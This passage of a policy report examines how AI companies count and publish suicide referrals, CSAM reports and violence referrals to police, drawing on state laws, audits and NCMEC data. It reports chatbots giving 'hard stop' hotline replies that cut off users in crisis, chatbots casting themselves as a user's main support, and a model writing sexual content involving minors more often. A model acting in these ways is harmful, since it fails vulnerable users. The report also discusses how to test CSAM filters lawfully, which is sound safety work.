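The numbers are much more useful if the operator counts cases instead of separate events, because readers can't tell from separate totals of referrals, questions and reviews how many people got no response. The operator could treat everything one user writes within 72 hours as one case. The report could then show, for example, that of 1,000 at-risk users, 900 got a referral, the chatbot asked 600 about their safety, staff reviewed 40 conversations, and 70 users got no response of any kind.

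AI companies mostly publish what their systems are supposed to do. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared six companies' public policies on self-harm as of February 2026 in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. Anthropic had a classifier that triggers a crisis banner. OpenAI described empathetic replies, grounding exercises (techniques for calming acute distress) and access to hotlines. Google's policy was to redirect a user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if its filter flagged a high probability of self-harm. Meta offered a classifier that was optional for outside developers, and xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy from DeepSeek. The companies were less consistent in documenting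 how they detect a crisis and judge whether their response worked.

As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company contacted police over a user's risk of suicide or connected the user directly to a human helper, though staff at some companies might review an imminent threat. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. Other reasons for caution are that some people avoid helplines because they fear being forced into a psychiatric hospital, and that a police visit can be dangerous for members of some minorities. An operator with OpenAI's policy would report zero emergency contacts, so it should state the policy beside that figure.

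### California's reporting duty

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over many interactions, which can include general-purpose products. *AB 1988* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a later bill that uses the same definition, lists ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

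An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts must get a notice that refers them to a crisis service. The operator has to publish details of the protocol on its website. Beginning July 1, 2027, it must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year:

- the "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year
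- its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users"
- its protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user"

The office then posts data from the reports on its website. The first reports should therefore cover 2026.

The report may include "only the information listed", apparently to protect users' privacy. But this also excludes harmless figures that readers need, such as the number of users or the classifier's precision. If one operator reports 5,000 referrals and another 500,000, the state's page may not show that the second has a thousand times as many users. Operators can still publish those figures elsewhere.

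The law doesn't define what counts as one referral either. If a user mentions suicide in six messages and sees the hotline number six times, the operator could count six referrals or one. It is also unclear whether a hotline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a "notification" or only a separate banner does. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Two operators could therefore set very different thresholds and both believe they comply.

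As amended in March 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would have required regular third-party audits, a count of how often the operator detected suicidal ideation, and a count of how often the chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Legislators removed all three requirements before they passed the law.

The second count would have been the only figure on the chatbot's own behavior, but it was badly designed. Question, Persuade, Refer, a common suicide prevention training program, teaches ordinary people to ask someone directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves. A chatbot that followed this advice would have added to the count each time, just like a chatbot that suggested suicide to a user who hadn't mentioned it. The final law has a similar problem. Its third item, read literally, requires operators to report how they stop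 the chatbot from discussing the subject at all.

### What makes the count rise or fall

If each flagged user gets one referral, the annual total is:

referrals = (users × share at risk × recall) + false alarms

Changing any of these terms changes the total. For example, a hypothetical operator has 10 million users, 15,000 of whom are at risk during the year. Its classifier flags 80% of those at risk, as well as 8,000 people who are not.

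| What changes | Referrals to at-risk users | False alarms | Published total | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| The product doubles in size | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| Twice as many of its users are at risk | 24,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 6,000 |
| The classifier becomes oversensitive | 12,000 | 28,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| The classifier catches only 40% of cases | 6,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 9,000 |

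The total reaches 40,000 both when the product grows and when the classifier sends hotline numbers to 20,000 more people who don't need them. The total falls in the last row, and a newspaper could easily report that as good news, even though three times as many at-risk users get no referral.

California's law probably encourages false alarms. Someone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so an operator takes a legal risk if it fails to refer a suicidal user, but little risk if it shows someone an unnecessary hotline number. An operator worried about lawsuits could therefore lower its classifier's threshold, which would raise its referral count.

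Two other states have adopted the same count of crisis referrals, but with different rules for what triggers a referral. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators in Washington must disclose the number on their websites and in their apps under a law that takes effect in January 2027. Washington includes eating disorders among the expressions of self-harm that operators must identify, while California's law doesn't mention them, so an operator could truthfully publish a higher number in Washington than in California for the same chatbot and conversations.

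### After the user declines help

A recent audit gives good reason to doubt that a count of referrals can distinguish one chatbot from another. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies to see what they do when a suicidal user turns down outside help.

Each conversation followed a three-phase script. First, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one of 15 opening messages, which clinicians had written at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and some intent to act. Then, when the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user declined again each time the chatbot repeated the recommendation, up to ten times. Finally, the user changed the subject and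 sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied. The researchers ran every opening message ten times on every chatbot, for 2,550 conversations in total.

They counted any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation as a referral. Every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

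The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after it was refused. Out of ten refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help after an average of 0.01, so it almost always stopped at the first one. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued after an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

The number of referrals an operator reports can depend heavily on whether it counts conversations or replies. Each chatbot had 150 conversations, and an operator that counted conversations with a referral would report 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. If it counted every reply with a referral, it would report about 1,640 for Gemini and 152 for Claude from the replies before the change of subject alone. California's law seems to permit either method.

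Ranking the models by number of referrals would put Gemini 3.7 Flash at the top and the four Claude models at the bottom, but ranking them by safety questions would give a quite different order. After the subject changed, Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which had kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals, asked in 90.7%. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers. When the user declined, it promised to stay and checked whether the user was safe, but it did not recommend outside help again.

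Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a user had refused it, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user. This omission is serious because the chatbot may be able to address the reason, such as cost or a fear of forced hospitalization. Chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking). Question, Persuade, Refer teaches people to connect someone in crisis with help and not to become that person's main support.

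The chatbots responded to severity in some ways. On average, they kept offering a referral through 1.26 more refusals when users had expressed intent than when users had a passive wish to be dead. The odds that the chatbot returned to the referral after the change of subject were also about ten times as high for users who had expressed intent.

In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer version persisted less. In the two OpenAI pairs, average persistence fell by about half. The researchers can't explain the decline. It isn't necessarily a loss of safety, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral that the user has refused. But readers would miss the change if an operator reported the same number of conversations with a referral before and after upgrading its model.

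The audit has important limits. The simulated user recited the same lines instead of explaining its refusals or changing its mind, as real people do. The researchers tested the models directly, without a system prompt, so the apps may behave differently. Under the policy Google had published in February, for example, the Gemini app might end such a conversation at the first referral. An AI model from xAI, whose Grok 4.7 was among the 17 chatbots, labeled the content of the replies, and one person checked 100 of them. The persistence figures are more reliable because they come from a separate judge that agreed with xAI's model on 98.6% of replies.

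The opening messages were also fairly direct, whereas the Stanford test with simulated teenagers included hints, which the chatbots often missed. Together the two tests suggest that chatbots refer nearly everyone who openly mentions suicide, and that the failures occur with users who only hint at it or who say no. A referral count leaves out users whose hints the chatbot misses and includes very little about those who say no.

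An operator could measure the second group from its own logs. Among users who declined a referral, it could report how often the chatbot asked why, how often it asked about their safety, and how often it dropped the subject.

### Hotline messages that end the conversation

A chatbot can make a referral in a way that leaves the user worse off. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and colleagues' warning about "hard stops", where the chatbot gives a hotline number and says nothing more. The referral may help, but stopping there can also be "a missed opportunity". People with suicidal thoughts often avoid professional care, and for some the chatbot is the only help they are willing to use at that moment. If it breaks off as soon as they mention suicide, they may feel abandoned and learn not to mention it again.

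The primer cites other work with similar findings. Four mental health professionals helped Santos and colleagues define five behaviors that a safe reply should include, such as inviting the user to keep talking. Few of the six chatbots the team tested consistently kept the conversation open or offered practical support. Judd and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicide risk.

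Someone in immediate danger needs a hotline number, but the clinicians object when it replaces a conversation. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by giving eight AI models about 3,250 social media posts about suicide or self-harm and labeling the replies. They counted a reply as engaged if the referral came with a real response to what the person had written, and as a form of refusal if the referral took the place of a response.

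By this standard Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the source of the posts, and most of the other models rarely did. But depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from Reddit had at least one problem on a list of 29, most often overlooking something in the post. When the researchers merely told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more but did not reliably reply better. Instructions written by clinicians reduced both refusals and problems.

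The percentages are weak evidence about today's leading products because most of the eight models are small, the posts were not conversations with a chatbot, and another AI model, GPT-5-nano, did the grading. The distinction is still useful for a transparency report. For example, an operator that reports 20,000 referrals could add that in 3,000 of them the user got only a hotline number.

Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff," in which the first helper puts the person directly in touch with the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. The workshop's participants considered warm handoffs from chatbots a largely unsolved problem. California's new children's safety law moves a little in this direction. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it will require an operator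 to alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line when a child is in imminent danger. An operator with such a connection could count how many users started a call and, if the crisis line agreed to share totals, how many reached a counselor. Those counts would be far more informative than the number of times a notice appeared on screen.

### Oregon's law

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all 12 require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further step for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

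Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislature, 2026), which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to addressing the problem found in the 17-chatbot audit. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", and the operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that is. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", so it might mean anything from another question to a call from a human.

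But Oregon doesn't require operators to disclose how many users continued to express suicidal thoughts or what the chatbot then did. By December 31 each year, an operator must post a report with the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year and the details of its protocol. The referral figures will be old. A referral from January 2027 may not appear until the end of December 2028, by which time the operator may have replaced its model several times.

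An earlier version of the bill would have sent the reports to the Oregon Health Authority, but the Oregon Legislature changed it to have them posted on a public website. Anyone who wants to compare operators will have to find each one's page, whereas California's law puts the data in one place.

Oregon's definition is also narrower than California's. It covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a personal dialogue. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot might argue that its product doesn't do all three, and so publish a referral count in California but not in Oregon.

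### Proposals to count more

Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute that has interviewed chatbot users and clinicians about emotional support, proposes a fuller set of figures in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026). Operators would tell state attorneys general or another agency how often they detected a crisis, how many false positives and false negatives they had, and the "time to handoff". They would also document changes to the model and keep records of each detected risk and the system's response. Independent auditors could examine these records.

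This would fix much of what is wrong with a referral count. False-positive figures would reveal the oversensitive classifier in the table above, and false-negative figures would reveal the one that misses 60% of cases. However, Oduro does not define the measures, and two of them could easily mislead.

An operator has to estimate its false negatives by sampling unflagged conversations. If it counted only those it learned about, for instance from complaints or lawsuits, it would report very few.

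Time to handoff has the same weakness as a platform's median response time. Suppose 100 users need a human, and the operator connects 60 of them but the other 40 never reach anyone. If the median for those 60 is three minutes, the operator can report a three-minute time to handoff, which leaves out the other 40. A better figure would be the share of all 100 who reached a human within a set time, such as five minutes. The operator also has to state what it means by a handoff, because if showing a link counts as one, the reported time will be close to zero.

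California's AB 1988, known as the PAUSE Act, would have required human review of some crisis conversations. It defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates a desire or intent to harm oneself or others. Operators would have to judge this from context, not from keywords alone. After the first such statement, the user would get a warning and the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statements in context, chosen a course of action and recorded the reasons.

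From 2028, operators would have reported to the Office of Suicide Prevention every credible crisis expression they detected, the length and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response. Unlike California's current count, these reports would have separated detection from response. Pause lengths would also have shown how quickly the moderators worked. If the reports had included the moderators' decisions, readers could have learned how many pauses were false alarms.

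The bill also has gaps. A user who clearly stated an intent to die and then stopped writing would get a warning but no human review, because the review requires a second statement. The bill also sets no time limit for the moderator's review. If 10,000 Californians a week triggered a pause and each review took ten minutes, an operator would need about 42 full-time moderators. If it had too few, the pauses could last for hours.

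The main dispute is whether a pause helps. According to the bill's findings, research on crisis counseling shows that interrupting a person's repetitive thoughts can make them less intense and impulsive. An earlier version of the bill therefore required a 20-minute pause with no human review. The nonprofit Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself be harmful, and a pause of unknown length looks much like the hard stops that McBain and colleagues criticize. The reports could have provided some evidence if operators had also counted how many users contacted the lifeline during a pause, how many returned afterward, and how many never did.

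The California Broadband & Video Association opposed AB 1988 because it considered the bill's definition of a companion chatbot too broad. The Assembly passed the bill, but the Senate's privacy committee canceled three hearings on it at the request of the bill's author, Gail Pellerin, the last on June 26, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026).

All of these proposals require operators to analyze what users write about their mental health. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may keep chat logs and sensitive guesses about their users, possibly in conflict with privacy law. Part of this privacy risk comes from the duty to detect a crisis, which operators in all 12 states have or will soon have, whatever they report. Counting what happened next increases the risk, because the operator has to link a user's messages over several days. The operator could limit the intrusion by deleting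 those links once it has calculated the totals.

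## Child sexual abuse material: what can be tested and counted

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell anyone when a user writes about suicide, but American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. They usually publish the number of reports they sent, even though those reports can describe very different events.

### Five events behind one figure

| Event | What a count of it reflects |
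|---|---|
| The company finds known images in its training data | How contaminated the data was, and how thoroughly the company searched |
| A user uploads an image | What users possess, and how well the company detects it |
| A user asks for new material | How many people try |
| The system generates an image | How often the safeguards failed |
| The chatbot writes sexual text or joins in role-play involving a minor | How often the model and its filters failed |

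Only generated images and text show that the chatbot itself failed. A company that reports 10,000 cases might have blocked 10,000 uploads of existing photographs, or its image generator might have made 10,000 new images.

A single incident can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks the chatbot to undress her, and the chatbot refuses. The company could count the request, the upload (which may be an ordinary school photo), or both. It needs to publish its counting rule, such as counting each incident once and stating how far it got.

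### What the law treats as CSAM

American federal law covers sexually explicit images of real children, computer-generated images indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act. Drawings and cartoons fall under a separate obscenity statute.

British law is broader. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs however they were made, including realistic AI images. A further category, "prohibited images", can include drawings.

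The European Union's 2011 directive covers real children and "realistic images" of children. It lets member states exempt a realistic image that someone makes and keeps only for private use, if no abuse images were used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading.

None of these definitions covers text alone, though text can break other laws. In Britain, for example, possessing written advice on sexually abusing children is a crime. A company whose own rules also forbid sexual stories about minors will count many more violations than one that applies the legal definition of CSAM, so each company has to state which definition it used.

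### How a report reaches the police

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that federal law requires American companies to report to the CyberTipline when they become aware of suspected CSAM, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking. The law does not require them to search for such cases, so a company that never scans its users' uploads can report very few and still comply.

1. The company finds something through an automated match, a classifier, a complaint or a human reviewer.
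2. It fills in the CyberTipline form. A useful report usually includes details of the user, the image and a possible location for the child or the offender.
3. NCMEC's software recognizes files that its staff have labeled before. Analysts review new ones, estimate the child's age and look for signs of immediate danger. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports.
4. NCMEC passes the report to the police force best placed to act. In the United States that is often a regional task force on internet crimes against children, or a federal agency if the state is unknown. NCMEC has partners in 170 countries and territories, and 77% of the 2025 reports involved users outside the United States.
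5. The police decide whether to investigate.

A company's published total covers only the second step. NCMEC sorts the reports into "referrals", which contain enough information for police to act, and "informational" reports, which contain too little or concern widely circulated images that NCMEC has received many times.

In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offense took place. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports lacked this information more than half the time, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Invoke AI and xAI (which makes Grok). NCMEC noted big improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. In April, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to technology companies that he was "alarmed" by reports with too little data for the police, according to The Washington Times (2026).

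A transparency report should give the share of CyberTipline reports that contained enough information to locate the offense. This is a fairer measure than the share that became referrals, which would be low for a company that catches many copies of one old image.

The legal duty to report also affects the totals. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to enticement and trafficking, and raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. Reports of child sex trafficking then rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes to the new law.

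### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times published NCMEC's figures for the first half of that year. Companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000. The newspaper reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images in its headline, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

Six months later, Bloomberg found that the reports came from scans in which Amazon compared data collected for AI training with a database of known CSAM. In Bloomberg's story, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports involved AI-generated images. The spokesperson also said that Amazon had deliberately set its detection threshold low, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

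Amazon later had people review the flagged files. Amazon now gives these figures for its 2025 training data:

| | Reports |
|---|---|
| Sent to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as CSAM | 4,376 |
| False positives, since retracted | 1,093,671 |

People first thought the reports showed a wave of AI-made images, then photographs of real victims. Within about a year, almost all of the reports turned out not to involve CSAM; the precision was 0.4%.

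The technique explains how this could happen. Software turns each image into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have confirmed as CSAM. To catch resized or edited copies, the software can accept hashes that are similar but not identical. The looser the match it accepts, the more innocent pictures it flags. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but those false flags still far outnumbered the few thousand true cases.

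Amazon could have discovered the problem by reviewing a random sample of just 1,000 flagged files. Reviewers would have found about four true cases, which would have been enough to show that nearly all the flags were wrong.

Even the true cases were of little use to the police at first. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost nothing about where the material came from or whether it was still online. Although Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, NCMEC had told the company that its reports were "inactionable". Amazon replied that it did not have the missing information because of how it sourced the data. It has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed files, so at least some of the information was recoverable.

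The reporting form contributed to the confusion. It has one checkbox for "Generative AI", and a company may tick it for an old photograph in training data, an upload, a written request or a newly generated image. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford University researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out that NCMEC had known about this ambiguity since at least February 2025. She asked NCMEC to offer more specific options. NCMEC answered that it was modernizing the form, but that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to put in it. Amazon's reports had not included the file or its hash.

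Both points are right. Better checkboxes would have shown in July 2025 that the reports concerned training data, but not that 99.6% of them were wrong.

### The other AI-related reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since divided the 1.5 million AI-related reports of 2025 by type:

| Subject of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | more than 12,000 |
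| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what happened | more than 133,000 |

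This breakdown is much more informative than a single total, but it still doesn't show how often an AI system produced CSAM. The 7,000 reports include both people who generated images and people who only possessed them. There is no separate count of users who made requests using only text. In about 40% of the reports that didn't come from Amazon, NCMEC could not tell how the user had used AI.

NCMEC's annual report combines three of these lines into a total of more than 182,000 cases of "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. About four-fifths of those are the reports without text prompts, which are weaker evidence of what the user was trying to make.

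The 2025 total for AI-related reports is 1.5 million with Amazon's reports included. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gave a total that roughly matches the number without them. Compared with the 67,000 reports of 2024, the increase is 22-fold with Amazon and sixfold without it. Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. That was a fair reading of NCMEC's statement to Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's later breakdown makes that conclusion look too optimistic, at least about attempts.

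OpenAI's totals are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

| First half of | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of child exploitation reports OpenAI filed rose 79-fold, while the number of pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the increase comes from how OpenAI files its reports. The total also includes supplemental reports, which OpenAI sends when it has more information about an especially serious case. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that OpenAI reports both uploads and requests. The published total doesn't separate the two or show whether ChatGPT complied with any of the requests.

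OpenAI has better evidence on that last question from its research on live conversations, where the rate of replies with sexual content involving minors rose fivefold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The company's child safety page does not mention this increase. It counts what OpenAI reported, which is mostly a record of users' behavior rather than of what the chatbot wrote.

Companies also often fail to notice, or at least to label, AI-generated images and videos. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in the reports they received from 2023 to 2025, but companies had labeled just over 11,000. These files came from every kind of online service, so the gap doesn't measure how chatbot companies in particular perform. But it is a good reason to check a company's own count of AI-generated files.

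Hotlines provide a count from outside the companies. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF, a British charity with a rare license to search for this material, finds images after someone has shared them and often can't know which system made them. Offenders also adapt freely available models for this purpose and run them privately, so the rise is weak evidence about any commercial chatbot.

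### Testing without committing a crime

A tester who persuades an image generator to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be committing a crime, whatever the motive, whereas persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice about suicide produces only a transcript. For this reason, the McGill audit of Canadian users' chatbots left CSAM out, and there is no independent figure for how often image generators fail to block it.

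In 2025, American federal law offered testers little protection. It provided a defense for someone who possessed fewer than three images of child sexual abuse and promptly destroyed or reported them. That might help a person who came across one by accident, but not a laboratory that planned to run 10,000 test prompts.

Testers can lawfully examine parts of the problem separately. For an image generator, they can check whether it will make sexual images of adults and whether it can make realistic images of children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so the company should assume that it can and rely on strong filters. A model that can't make sexual images at all is much safer. These tests measure ability and can't give a failure rate, because the model may have learned to refuse the combination.

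The company can also disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that decides which requests reach it. If testers write 5,000 forbidden requests and the filter lets 50 through, the company learns, without making any images, that 1% would have reached the generator. Later safeguards would probably have stopped some of those 50, so the 1% overstates the risk for requests like these. The testers still need lawyers, since some kinds of text are illegal in some countries.

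For a chatbot that writes text, the usual tests work almost unchanged, and OpenAI and Anthropic already run them.

Hash matching is the easiest safeguard to test. A company can add the hashes of a few hundred harmless pictures to its list, send altered copies through the system, and count the matches. It can then send a million ordinary pictures and count the false alarms. But hash matching finds only copies of known images, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well the company detects newly generated ones. Detecting those requires a classifier that recognizes new material. OpenAI uses one from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, along with blocklists from the IWF.

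### Authorised testers in Britain

In the United Kingdom, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on June 29, 2026, let the government create a legal defense for people it authorizes to test whether a technology can produce illegal material. The defense can apply to offenses that include making and possessing indecent images of children, publishing obscene articles and possessing written guidance on abuse, so it could cover tests of a chatbot's text as well as its images. The government may attach conditions to an authorization, make it a crime to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorization.

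These sections only give ministers a power. Nobody can use the defense until ministers write the regulations and authorize someone. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that they had done so.

The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned a group of experts to oversee testing, prevent leaks and protect the researchers, who may find the work distressing. If only developers receive authorization, each will test its own model, and the public will again depend on companies' figures about themselves.

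The sections don't require any company to submit its model for testing or publish the results. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The British defense also has no force abroad. If a tester in London got an American company's system to generate an illegal image on a server in Virginia, the company would still have to deal with it under American law. An equivalent American defense would help testing much more, because so many leading developers are in the United States.

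### The industry's own guidance

The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against online child sexual exploitation, published advice for AI developers in 2026 titled *Transparency reporting for generative AI*. It applies the coalition's existing framework, which covers a company's policies, the processes that put them into practice, and the outcomes.

For outcomes, it recommends that every company publish how much material it identified and acted on, how many accounts it acted on, and how many reports it sent to outside authorities. It encourages AI developers to give separate figures for training data and for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the safeguards. Otherwise a company that tested its model more thoroughly could seem to have more dangerous users. Companies may also count the prompts that led to a refusal or a closed conversation.

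The advice on policies and processes is sensible too. A company should explain how it obtains and cleans its training data, and how much a model has to change before the company repeats its safety tests. It can describe separately how the model handles accidental violations, direct requests and attempts to get around the rules.

But the guidance would not have prevented the Amazon mistake. Amazon could have published that it identified 1,098,047 items and sent 1,098,047 reports, all from training data, and still met the recommendations on outcomes. The recommended figures don't include the share of flags that were correct or how often the system generated forbidden material. The second is the most important figure for an AI company. Members fund the Tech Coalition, and Amazon sits on its board, which may explain why the recommended figures mostly describe what companies did about their users.

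Several members have also signed a set of principles that Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. Under these principles, companies should develop models in ways that address child safety risks, release them only after testing them for those risks, and keep them safe afterward. Thorn encourages companies to publish regular progress reports.

Amazon, which signed in April 2024, describes its progress on the same page as its 2025 CSAM figures. It scans training data, blocks exploitative prompts and replies, and adds invisible watermarks to the images its models make, which can help police distinguish them from photographs of real children. It has also improved its detection system and promises more useful reports. On the main question of whether its models generate CSAM, Amazon writes that it is "not aware of any instances".

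That sentence would be much more informative with numbers. A company that found nothing after testing 50,000 lawful substitute prompts and reviewing a large sample of live output has good reason to be reassured, but a company that never looked could write the same sentence. Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg, that it searches its training data and has not reported any CSAM from it, needs similar detail. David Thiel, who has studied CSAM in training data, warns that filtering always leaves some errors, so readers would want to know how much data the company scanned, what method it used, and how well that method performed on planted test images.

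### What a company can publish safely

The Tech Coalition warns companies not to reveal details that offenders could exploit. The concern is serious, but it applies to far fewer figures than companies now withhold.

| Publish | Keep for authorities and vetted testers |
|---|---|
| Cases for each of the five events, with suspected and confirmed cases separate | Prompts that got past the safeguards |
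| Share of flags that reviewers confirmed, and the size of the sample | Exact matching thresholds |
| Share of reports with enough information to locate the offense | Names of blocked sites and search terms |
| Failure rates for text and for the request filter | Breakdowns that identify an unrepaired weakness |
| Number of items scanned, and the amount of testing | Test images, and anything that could identify a victim |

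None of the figures in the left column explains how to make an image. The false-positive count may embarrass a company, but knowing that 99.6% of Amazon's flags were wrong does not help an offender.

Failure rates are the hardest results to disclose safely. If one company reported that its filter let through 0.1% of forbidden requests and another reported 5%, offenders would know which company's model to use. But they already share such advice. In 2023 the IWF found a guide to making CSAM with one mainstream image model circulating on dark web forums. Parents, schools and operators choosing a model have no comparable source. A company with a 5% rate should fix the filter first, then publish both the old and new rates by a fixed deadline, so that it can't delay indefinitely.

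Companies should apply the same delay to breakdowns by language or type of request. If a filter works in English but fails in Portuguese, the company should tell the authorities immediately and the public once it has fixed the fault. The Tech Coalition suggests that companies publish the most common types of forbidden prompt. This is safe only if the types are broad, such as "altering a photograph of a real child", because a list detailed enough to show which wording worked would teach people how to get past the filter.

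## Threats of violence: reporting human review and referrals to police

American companies must report suspected CSAM, but they mostly decide for themselves whether to tell police that a user has threatened to kill someone. OpenAI sometimes does, and in October 2026 it reported making more than 200 law enforcement referrals in three months. These are reports about users that a company sends to police on its own initiative. To judge whether OpenAI made too many or too few, readers need to know how it chose those cases and what happened to them afterward.

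### From a flag to the police

OpenAI described most of the process in its community safety post of April 28, 2026. The last row of this table covers what happens after OpenAI refers a case to police.

| Stage | What happens | Numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools pick out an account or conversation | Users flagged |
| Human review | Trained staff read the conversation and look at the user's earlier behavior, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it | Users reviewed, and how many cases ended each way |
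| Ban | OpenAI disables the account and tries to stop the user from opening another | Users banned for violence, appeals, reversals, and banned users who came back |
| Investigation | Staff assess the more serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioral experts on difficult ones | Cases investigated, and how many the investigators wanted to refer |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Users referred, and the time since the flag |
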